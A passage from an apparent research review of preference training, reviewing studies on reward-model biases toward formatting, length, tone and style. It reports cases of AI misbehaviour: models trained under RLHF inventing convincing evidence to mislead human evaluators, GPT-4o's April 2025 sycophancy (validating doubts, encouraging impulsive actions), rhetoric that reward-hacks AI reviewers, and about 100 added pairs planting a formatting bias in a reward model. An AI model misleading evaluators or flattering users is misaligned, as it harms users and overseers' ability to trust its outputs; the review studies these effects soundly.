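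The drop for vagueness is evidence against the strong conclusion. Ordinary-looking preference pairs taught a reward model to favour a few specific claims over many broad ones, which is partly a judgement about coverage. But the preferences in the new pairs came from the researchers' prior decision that vagueness was bad, not from people comparing the answers. Most of the test questions on vagueness came from people seeking detailed help with research papers, so a blanket penalty suited those questions. Such a penalty can go too far, as it did with lists. The original models favoured lists about as much as people did, and retraining made them favour lists too little.

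A fixed list of features can also miss what a reward model responds to. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why one answer scored higher than another. They tested each reason by adding the behaviour it described to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Even after training, only 38% to 48% of the proposed reasons changed both scores in the expected direction.

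### How few pairs it takes to teach a formatting preference

Formatting is easier to isolate than vagueness, since a researcher can remove bold type without changing the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested seven models on six patterns, using 200 pairs of answers for each, one with the pattern and one without. The version with bold type won between 37.5% and 99.25% of the time, depending on the model, and the version with emoji won between 15% and 97.25%. Several of these preferences matched the models' training data. A general preference for whatever is most visible does not explain the results, since it should have led every reward model to score the emoji version higher.

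Zhang and colleagues also deliberately taught a reward model these preferences. They began with pairs from UltraFeedback whose quality scores clearly differed, and deleted every example containing the pattern they wanted to study. They then added a few matched pairs in which the formatted version was always the preferred answer.

| Matched pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
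|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full set contained 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to raise the list version's win rate from about half to more than two-thirds. A chat model that Zhang and colleagues trained with the biased reward models used the favoured formatting more often.

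This result is usually read as a warning about how easily a bias gets in, but it also shows how few preference pairs can be enough to teach a preference. The added pairs differed only in their use of lists, the same format always won, and the rest of the data contained no evidence about lists. Under those conditions, a hundred labels taught a preference that tens of thousands of other labels had not. A developer might hope to teach coverage in the same way, but would probably need far more pairs, because the points an answer should cover change with the question.

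### Intended and unintended features

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) call the qualities developers want a dataset to teach target features, and anything else a reward model learns from it spoiler features. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every text in the HH-RLHF dataset for its two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and for 17 possible spoilers, including eloquence and positive sentiment. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to a reward model's score with the other features held constant.

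The researchers compared an open reward model trained on HH-RLHF and three other datasets with an earlier version trained only on the other three. Harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points in the earlier version but raised it by 2.09 in the later one, while the credit for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Adding the HH-RLHF preference pairs therefore moved credit from presentation to content, the reverse of what the third premise predicts.

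Harmlessness is a favourable case, though. Like the refusals in Arena's votes, it is much easier to recognise than a good choice of points.

The later model still gave the higher score to the rejected text in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice in only 34% of the pairs where both versions of the model disagreed with people, but in 86% of the pairs where both versions agreed with people. Revel and colleagues suspect that some of the human labels are noisy. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither text.

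They also had a small language model rewrite 1% of the dataset in a different tone while keeping the meaning. This reward model was only mildly sensitive to tone, and its agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect, raising the odds of a new disagreement by 12% to 13%.

### Writing matched for correctness and length

The closest test of the argument is WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025). The texts are all correct and of similar length, so a reward model has to judge the writing by other qualities.

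Twenty language models each wrote five texts for every prompt. The prompts covered 51 kinds of writing, from poems and fantasy stories to cover letters and product manuals. An automatic check removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the text was creative and good enough to publish, and a 2 meant it was competent but predictable. Two texts became a pair if their scores differed by at least one point, at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, and their lengths were not too far apart.

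The researchers tested ordinary reward models, which return a score directly, and generative ones, which write out their reasoning before giving a judgement. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model ranked first the text that the annotators had scored higher.

| Reward model | Writes reasoning first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
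| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The ordinary models averaged 52.7% over both languages, barely better than guessing. The three generative models averaged about 65%. The abstract contrasts the 52.7% with 81.8% for generative models, but 81.8% is the score of the best one in its better language.

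Ying and colleagues conclude that current RLHF methods mainly learn to detect objective errors, and that judging subjective quality may require a model to reason before it decides. The results don't establish the stronger claim that preference labels contain the information about good writing but a model that returns only a score fails to extract it.

Reasoning doesn't explain the highest score. Two of the generative models have about seven billion parameters and write out their reasoning, yet one scored 25 points higher than the other in English. The gap must come from their different base models or some difference in their training. Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general-purpose language models as judges, instructing them to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. These averaged about 54%, and the reasoning models among them did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3 scored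 48.1% in English.

RM-Mistral-7B, one of the ordinary models, got 62.6% of the English pairs right. That is far too many to be luck with 1,200 pairs, and it matches the larger of the two DeepSeek-based models. The group average also includes AceMath, a reward model for mathematics. AceMath's English results are identical to Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error in one of the two rows.

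Most importantly, all of these models learned from other data, not from the benchmark's labels, before they had to predict the annotators' judgements. An ordinary reward model may do badly because its training pairs included few judgements of creative writing. A generative one may do well because it learned something about good writing from its original training text and could use that while reasoning. We couldn't learn from either result what preference labels contain. A cleaner experiment would start from one language model, train both kinds of reward model on the same pairs and test them on new pairs of the same sort.

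#### What still varies within the pairs

The benchmark's matching on length is looser than it sounds. In English, the standard deviation of length is about 1,802 for the chosen texts and about 593 for the rejected texts. These figures would be close if the two texts in each pair were nearly the same length. The gap between them means that the differences in length within pairs have a standard deviation of at least 1,200, though a few very long texts could account for much of that.

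Answers matched for correctness and length can also differ in style, tone, coverage and structure all at once. Under the annotators' guidelines, which cover several of these qualities, a text can score 1 either for awkward word choice or for following a rigid template, such as a subheading at the start of every paragraph. A reward model that fails on these pairs may therefore be failing to recognize good structure, good style or original ideas.

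The emphasis on creativity is another limit, because a short story gets a 2 if it is predictable, but that might be exactly right for an answer to the butter question. The texts are also much longer than most chat answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, gives a median length of about 2,179 tokens.

The gap between ordinary and generative reward models extends beyond poetry and fiction to genres closer to what people ask chatbots to write. On English functional documents, such as cover letters, meeting minutes and manuals, the ordinary models averaged 54% and the generative ones 72%.

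Ying and colleagues also emphasize how unstable the models are across genres, noting that one model's results range from 21.7% to 81.8%. The 81.8% figure comes from Chinese poetry, where most results are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 pairs. Someone guessing on 11 pairs would get at least nine right or at least nine wrong about 7% of the time. With several models and 16 combinations of genre and language, a few extreme results are to be expected.

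The benchmark gives good reason to doubt that the most common kind of reward model recognises good writing without easy cues. It doesn't show whether the cause is the labels, the design of the model or a shortage of suitable training pairs. Only the last two could be fixed without replacing preference judgements.

### A contrast pattern and six kinds of rewriting

Two studies from 2026 tested finer rhetorical choices. The first looked at sentences of the form "X rather than Y". These express contrast, one of the relations in rhetorical structure theory, so the study is a small test of whether reward models respond to how the parts of a text relate.

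*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* took 424 sentences of the form "X rather than Y" from research papers and made two altered versions of each, one without the "rather than Y" clause and one that replaced it with a clause of about the same length that contained no contrast. Four reward models from the Skywork family then scored each version as the next sentence of the paper.

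The original scored higher than the shortened version in 76% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. More than half of the average gain came from having another clause, since the replacement clause raised the score by that much too. But the original also scored higher than the replacement in 67% to 71% of cases, and differences in sentiment did not explain this. The models were therefore rewarding something beyond length and tone, which could be either the contrast or the information in Y, because the replacement clause changes both.

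Human raters showed the same tendency. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which people rated, an answer containing "rather than" had 37% and 24% higher odds of winning, respectively, at equal length. In UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, the phrase made no difference. The favored answers may again have had other merits.

It is less clear whether this preference leads a chat model to overuse the pattern. Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, used the pattern no more after preference training than before. Recent commercial models use it heavily, but outsiders can't examine their training data. A reader may also find the contrast helpful once but irritating when it is repeated, which a score for a single sentence can't reflect.

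The second study, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), altered whole papers. It used two language models to rewrite each of 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, along six dimensions. For each dimension, one version strengthened the quality and another weakened it. Five AI reviewers then gave each version an overall rating, using the conference's guidelines. The table shows the average change from the original paper's rating.

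| Dimension | Strengthened | Weakened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Confidence of claims to novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Elaborate language hardly affected the reviewers' ratings, which depended much more on what a paper emphasised and how boldly it made its claims. The dimension closest to structure is the prominence of the contributions, meaning whether a paper announces them or works them into the narrative, and it had a fairly small effect. A stricter prompt, which told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment, lowered the ratings by 1.36 points on average but did not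 consistently reduce the effect of the rewriting.

After any rewriting, ratings tended to rise for papers with low first ratings and fall for papers with high ones. Partly random ratings would produce this pattern, because an unusually low or high rating is usually followed by a more ordinary one. The gap between a paper's strengthened and weakened versions is more reliable than the change from its first rating, since both versions start from the same paper and first rating.

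Li and colleagues instructed the rewriting models to preserve the scientific content, but their automatic checks covered only items such as citations, labels and code. A version with narrower claims may therefore claim less in substance, so a lower rating could be fair. Human reviewers did not rate the rewritten papers, so nobody knows whether they would have reacted differently. Still, the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI models notice only surface features, because the AI reviewers responded more to emphasis than to vocabulary, even if they sometimes mistook confidence for merit, as human raters do.

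### Style in the verdicts of AI judges

AI judges label several preference datasets, so reward models trained on that data can learn the judges' biases. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, concluded that AI judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. They found no correlation between the judges' preferences and results on a benchmark that combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, safety and instruction-following.

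They also had four judges, the newest from October 2024, score answers on separate factors as well as overall. The style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because the same judge produced both scores, which may reflect a halo effect like the one among crowdworkers. The lack of correlation with the 19 tests is better evidence that the judges were not measuring substance.

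Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges preferred the sycophantic version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split. Zhang and colleagues, using data from voting sites and benchmarks, found that people and GPT-4 both favored answers with bold type and lists, but GPT-4 usually favored them more strongly.

Newer judges are better in some respects. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges and reward models for twelve biases and found severe biases in most of the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a reward model from the second Skywork series, both from 2025. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two judges from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o generation with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of two answers, which often changed the verdicts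 of older judges, hardly affected the newest ones, but an emotional tone still affected them.

When the researchers padded the better of two answers, all five of the 2026 judges changed their verdicts against it often enough for the researchers to call this a bias. Earlier AI judges had favoured longer answers. The 2026 judges were told to ignore length, but padding also makes an answer less clear, so a judge that marks down a padded answer may be doing what a sensible reader would do.

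The same study includes a small test of whether models can recognise clear writing when the facts are equal. For 533 questions in mathematics and science, GPT-4 Turbo had written two answers that were meant to be equally correct and complete, with one less clear and coherent. Lukassen and colleagues gave some of these pairs to eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. A typical model picked the clearer answer 99% of the time. This suggests that models can detect at least an obvious difference in clarity without writing out their reasoning.

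The typical model's accuracy fell to 42% when the researchers rewrote the clearer answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Some changed verdicts may be reasonable, since an angry solution to a maths problem may well deserve a lower mark. But the result fits the argument that an obvious feature can outweigh a subtler one, even in a model that recognises the subtler one well in isolation.

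A better prompt may reduce such effects. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) reports that warning frontier models about biases, or having them review their own verdicts, made them less susceptible to false authority, confident wording and formatting. The questions had clear factual answers, so the judges could check their verdicts against the facts. That check would not help a judge choose between two true answers about butter that differ only in coverage.

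## Changes in length, tone and accuracy after preference training

A reward model's biases affect users only if training passes them on to the chat model. To see whether it does, researchers compare a model before and after preference training. The cleanest comparisons change only the preference training, but several of the best-known studies changed something else too.

### Longer answers and better answers

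Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's apparent benefit comes from length. They trained small models on three sets of preference pairs:

- WebGPT has people's choices between answers to open-ended questions.
- Stack has answers to technical questions, and the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes.
- RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote both answers, after prompts designed to make one better than the other.

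Answers became longer on all three, and the reward model's scores rose. To find how much of the rise was due to length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and measured how much scores rose within each range. The rest of the rise came from the shift towards longer answers.

In a second experiment, a formula replaced the reward model and scored each answer only by how close its length was to a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Simulated raters built from language models then compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model.

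| Dataset | Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is probably too low, because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length groups contained both. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the figure was 15.1%. Stack's share is high because its answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

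The length formula did about as well as the learned reward on every dataset, even though it doesn't depend on what an answer says. But its gains didn't come from length alone, so this result doesn't show that preference pairs teach a model only about length. On WebGPT, the model trained with the formula averaged 118 tokens per answer and won 56% of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of 48%.

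Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages repetition, so the model has to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. A reward for length may therefore have improved coverage by accident, though they did not measure coverage. The simulated raters may also have been biased towards longer answers.

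The preference labels favoured longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Yet when the reward models scored several answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

The researchers tried removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the chat model trained on the balanced pairs wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and beat the ordinary RLHF model in 57% of comparisons. This is good evidence that preference pairs can teach something other than length once the preferences are no longer tied to length. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on balanced pairs was right only 52.6% of the time. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation with length, and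 the resulting chat model lost to the ordinary one. Stack was the largest of the three datasets, with 100,000 pairs to WebGPT's 19,600, which may partly explain why balancing worked there.

Later results confirm that preference training often, but not always, makes answers longer. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used direct preference optimisation on a model ten times as large, and its answers to general instructions became 64% longer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) trained one model with five methods meant to improve accuracy. One method made answers longer and another cut many of them to a single word, depending on what the reward favoured.

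### Style and honesty features inside a model

Training may also change a model in ways that are harder to see than changes in length. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, restricted training so that they could inspect what it changed. They left the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 unaltered and attached a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activity as a combination of features. They then trained a small add-on to strengthen or weaken those features, using preference pairs from UltraFeedback and a variant of direct preference optimisation.

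A language model sorted the features into categories based on their written descriptions. "Style" covered formatting, lists and punctuation, while "alignment" covered concepts such as honesty, ethics and safety. The researchers didn't measure honesty separately from ethics and safety.

In the smaller model, style features made up 19% of active features before training. The add-on raised that share by 155%, to about half, and lowered the share of alignment features by 44%. In the larger model, the add-on raised the share of style features by 256% and lowered the share of alignment features by 54%.

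Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time. The table shows the training loss, which is lower when the model fits the preference pairs better.

| Condition | Loss, smaller model | Loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No add-on | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full add-on | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
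| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New add-on trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the smaller model, switching off the changes to style features undid 58% of the improvement in fit, compared with 1% for alignment features. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking" and conclude that the model uses presentation as a stand-in for quality.

The evidence from the larger model is less clear. Switching off the changes to style features undid 21% of the improvement, and even switching off both groups undid less than half.

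The last row weakens the conclusion further. When the researchers trained a new add-on that couldn't change style features, the larger model still achieved about 96% of the original improvement. Style seems to have been a convenient way to fit the preferences, but not the only way. Some of the remaining features may affect style even if their descriptions don't mention it, so the result doesn't prove that the new add-on learned substance.

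The style and alignment feature groups leave out most of what matters for choosing what to cover and how to arrange it. For example, a feature that helps a model pick the relevant point about butter would probably fit neither group. An AI judge produced the labels in UltraFeedback, so the results may not hold for human preferences.

The models with the add-on also stopped working properly. The larger one's score on a school mathematics test fell from 76% to zero, and its win rate on a general benchmark fell from 35% to 0.2%. With ordinary preference training instead, the same model scored 78% on the mathematics test. The add-on therefore shows one way to fit UltraFeedback's preferences, and ordinary training may fit them differently.

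### Vocabulary

Changes in vocabulary are easier to check in working chat models. In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) took 42,000 medical abstracts from before ChatGPT, gave models the first half of each, and compared the models' continuations with the real second halves. For each of six model families, they tested a base model, which had only its original training on text, and the finished chat model.

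They recorded how often each word appeared at least once in a passage of 50 words. If H, B and I are the percentages for people, the base model and the chat model, the triangulated preference shift is

min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H).

The shift is how much more often the chat model uses a word than people or the base model do, whichever difference is smaller, minus any overuse already present in the base model. If a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the chat model's, the shift is 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points.

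Across the six families, the average shift from base to chat models was 7.5 points for "furthermore", 6.5 for "additionally", 5.7 for "highlight" and 5.2 for "crucial". The word "suggest" shows why the comparison with base models matters. Chat models used it 9.3 points more often than people did, but base models already overused it by 9.6 points, so later training can't explain the overuse.

Despite its name, the measure doesn't isolate preference training, because developers also fine-tune chat models on example answers. Separating the effects of the two requires a model from each stage, as in the earlier comparison of Tülu 3 releases. The later training wasn't all harmful. In five of the six families, the chat model's overall word use was closer to people's than the base model's, although this reversed in four families when the researchers counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

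Words such as "furthermore" and "additionally" introduce another point without showing how it relates to the last. Word counts can't show whether the increase in these words reflects a change in structure, towards lists of separate points, or only a new way of introducing the same points.

### Factual accuracy

Early results suggested that preference training made models more truthful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained with RLHF, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 or a version of it fine-tuned only on example answers. The test, TruthfulQA, was built around common misconceptions. When working from a supplied text, however, InstructGPT made things up more often than that fine-tuned version, though less often than GPT-3.

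Later results on TruthfulQA are also mixed. Ferrao and colleagues found that ordinary preference training raised the smaller Gemma model's score from 55.8% to 61.4% but lowered the larger model's from 61.0% to 59.4%.

TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, so its scores are weak evidence of how accurate long, detailed answers are. Lin and colleagues checked each statement in such answers, before and after the model was trained with direct preference optimisation.

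| Type of prompt | True statements per answer | False statements per answer | Average share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% |
| General factual instructions | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% |
| Knowledge-intensive instructions | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% |

The longer answers contained more false statements and more true ones on all three tests. The share of true statements changed by no more than three percentage points, and on one test it rose. About 30% of the statements added to the biographies were true, compared with nearly 90% of those added on the knowledge-intensive instructions. Pressure to say more seems to harm accuracy most when the model has little reliable knowledge to add.

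The model itself supplied the preference labels in this experiment, so the result is only weak evidence about human raters. Fine-tuning on answers written by people also reduced accuracy more than preference training did. With a few sample biographies in its prompt, the original model wrote biographies in which 53.1% of statements were true, and fine-tuning on the human-written answers lowered this to 44.7%. Lin and colleagues think that training a model on answers containing facts it doesn't know teaches it to state things it doesn't know.

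A smaller experiment supports that explanation. The researchers built pairs of biographies in which the preferred one came from a model with access to reference material and the rejected one came from the same model without it. The preferred biographies were more accurate, but training on these pairs lowered the share of true statements from 35.7% to 23.5%. When both biographies came from the model's own knowledge and the more accurate one was preferred, a comparable model improved from 37.9% to 41.6%. Training a model to prefer more accurate answers can therefore make it less accurate if it learns to imitate their detail without having the knowledge behind it.

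In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tested seven chat models on a wider range of questions. Ordinary direct preference optimisation increased the share of answers with noticeable factual errors in five models and reduced it in two. Most increases were small, such as from 7.2% to 9.2%. The two models that improved had started with by far the highest error rates, 42.4% and 43.2%. Preference training may help a model that makes many such errors and slightly harm one that doesn't, but seven models are too few to establish this.

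The researchers then labelled each answer as factual or not. When the preferred answer was false and the rejected one true, they swapped the two, and they gave extra weight to pairs that differed in factuality. This produced fewer errors than ordinary preference training in all seven models, and fewer than the starting model in six. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the factuality labels for training and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect that model's particular criteria for factuality.

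Amatya and colleagues give reasons to be cautious about such gains. In October 2026 they reported the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods of training for accuracy, including FLAME, which Lin and colleagues had proposed. FLAME adds preference pairs in which the more accurate answer wins, and avoids example answers that contain facts unfamiliar to the model. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with FLAME, its biographies became more accurate, but it won only 37.7% of general helpfulness comparisons against ordinary preference training. The original study had reported a 51.2% win rate and no loss of helpfulness.

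In another comparison, all five methods started from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Apart from one small gain on biographies and one misleading result, none significantly improved on it. The misleading result came from FAITH, a method designed around short questions. Its biographies had the highest share of supported statements, at only about 37%, but averaged fewer than one supported statement each.

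Another method, FactGRPO, rewards supported statements even if they are barely relevant to the question. Its reward included a term for relevance, but this had little effect. About 36% of its biographies contained true but irrelevant statements, and the reward rose with their number. For the butter question, such a reward could favour an answer that added an accurate history of dairy farming. Separating accuracy from the other features therefore isn't enough to teach a model what to cover.

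These results don't rule out larger gains. Amatya and colleagues ran each training method only once, and often for less time than the original researchers had. They ran FactGRPO for about a tenth of its published training. They also found that preference training or reinforcement learning changed little after the earlier fine-tuning on example answers, perhaps because the fine-tuning had already set the length and format of the answers.

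### Approval without correctness

If raters can't easily check an answer, preference training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with 45 people. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to test it.

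For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
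| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but evaluators approved of their outputs more often. With the second reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

The models also argued differently after training. Before, a model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence or picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. These are changes in what the models covered and how they arranged it, so the reward did guide rhetorical strategy, but in a way that served readers badly. This evidence comes from the researchers' reading of examples, not from a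 count.

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that optimising for human approval can encourage models to mislead people, but they found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the code cut them to 482 before passing them to the model during training, so in most cases the model didn't have the information it needed to find the right answer. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

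The critics first reproduced the original pattern with the Arena-based reward, in which the score rose but accuracy didn't. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore mattered, but it may not have been the only cause of the original result.

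In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defended both choices. They said popular training software often shortens texts and many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The critics object that the original paper mentions neither choice.

The critique doesn't undermine all of the original evidence. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. The fault was less severe in the programming task, where the code shortened about 30% of the problem descriptions. Their corrected experiment also isn't an ordinary test of preference training, because the reward model's instructions were to judge whether the answer was correct.

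The original experiment is best read as a test of training with a reward that contains almost no information about the truth. A model can still learn to argue better under those conditions. The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary preference training has this effect, since raters and reward models usually have some chance of recognising a wrong answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

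Tone also changed in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

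OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and appeal to users. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI believes that its changes to GPT-4o together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and that this probably made the problem worse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published no experiment that removes the changes one by one, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the ratings.

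Several kinds of test missed the problem before release:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Such trials track ratings, usage and choices between two answers.
- Expert testers noticed a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy.

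OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, but later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the model had become too sycophantic.

Unlike a preference pair, a thumbs-up rates one answer without showing the user an alternative. But choices between two answers can also favour agreement, and the users' choices in the trial didn't reveal the fault. The change affected coverage as well as tone, because a model that encourages an impulsive decision may leave out the reasons against it. OpenAI described the update's behaviour only in general terms, so its account doesn't show how often the model did this.

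## Coverage and structure in human and model answers

Researchers who study preference training have measured length, vocabulary and accuracy far more often than coverage or structure. Most evidence on coverage and structure comes from comparing models' answers with people's answers to the same questions. These comparisons show clear differences, but few identify which part of training caused them.

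### How DiscoTrace describes an answer

In *DiscoTrace*, Srikanth and colleagues represent an answer as a sequence of steps with three layers of annotation:

1. A parse based on rhetorical structure theory marks the answer's units and how they relate.
2. On top of the parse, labels mark discourse acts, meaning what each part of the answer does in response to the question.
3. Each act is paired with the reading of the question that it addresses.

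Suppose someone answers the butter question like this: "I assume you mean is it safe. Salted butter is fine overnight, because salt slows bacteria. It does go stale faster in a warm kitchen." The table shows roughly how the three layers would look for this answer. The relation names come from *DiscoTrack* (2025), a separate benchmark that tests whether models can follow the structure of a text. The act names are informal.

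| Unit | Relation | Act | Reading of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I assume you mean is it safe." | Frame (sets the scene) | States a reading | Safety |
| "Salted butter is fine overnight," | Main point | Gives an answer | Safety |
| "because salt slows bacteria." | Explanation (gives a reason) | Supports the answer | Safety |
| "It does go stale faster in a warm kitchen." | Conjunction (adds a point) | Adds information | Flavour |

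The survey of readings would follow a different sequence, answering first about safety, then flavour, then baking. The readings an answer addresses capture much of its coverage, and the order of its acts captures much of its structure, so a researcher can compare rhetorical strategies without relying on word counts or bullet points.

The models did not match the rhetorical diversity of the study's nine human communities, even when prompted to follow a particular community's answering guidelines. Their answers were broad because they addressed interpretations of the question that human answerers left out.

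Rhetorical structure is hard to label reliably. Liu and Zeldes (2023), in *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?*, found that automatic parsers trained on a standard collection of news articles did not generalise well, even to other news. Forum answers are often less tidy than news or model-written text. If a parser makes more mistakes on them, those mistakes could be mistaken for greater variety in human answers.

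### How many readings an answer addresses

An earlier study by the same researchers, *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, measured breadth directly. Srikanth and colleagues took 500 questions from the Reddit forum r/NoStupidQuestions and had two language models list possible readings of each. A third model checked which readings each answer addressed. Twelve chat models answered the same questions in five sentences or fewer.

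The average human answer addressed 44% of the listed readings, while the average model answer addressed 77%. All twelve models scored between 75% and 80%, although the smallest had two billion parameters and the largest open ones had 70 billion or more. On 84% of the questions, the models as a group addressed every reading the human answerers did, and sometimes more.

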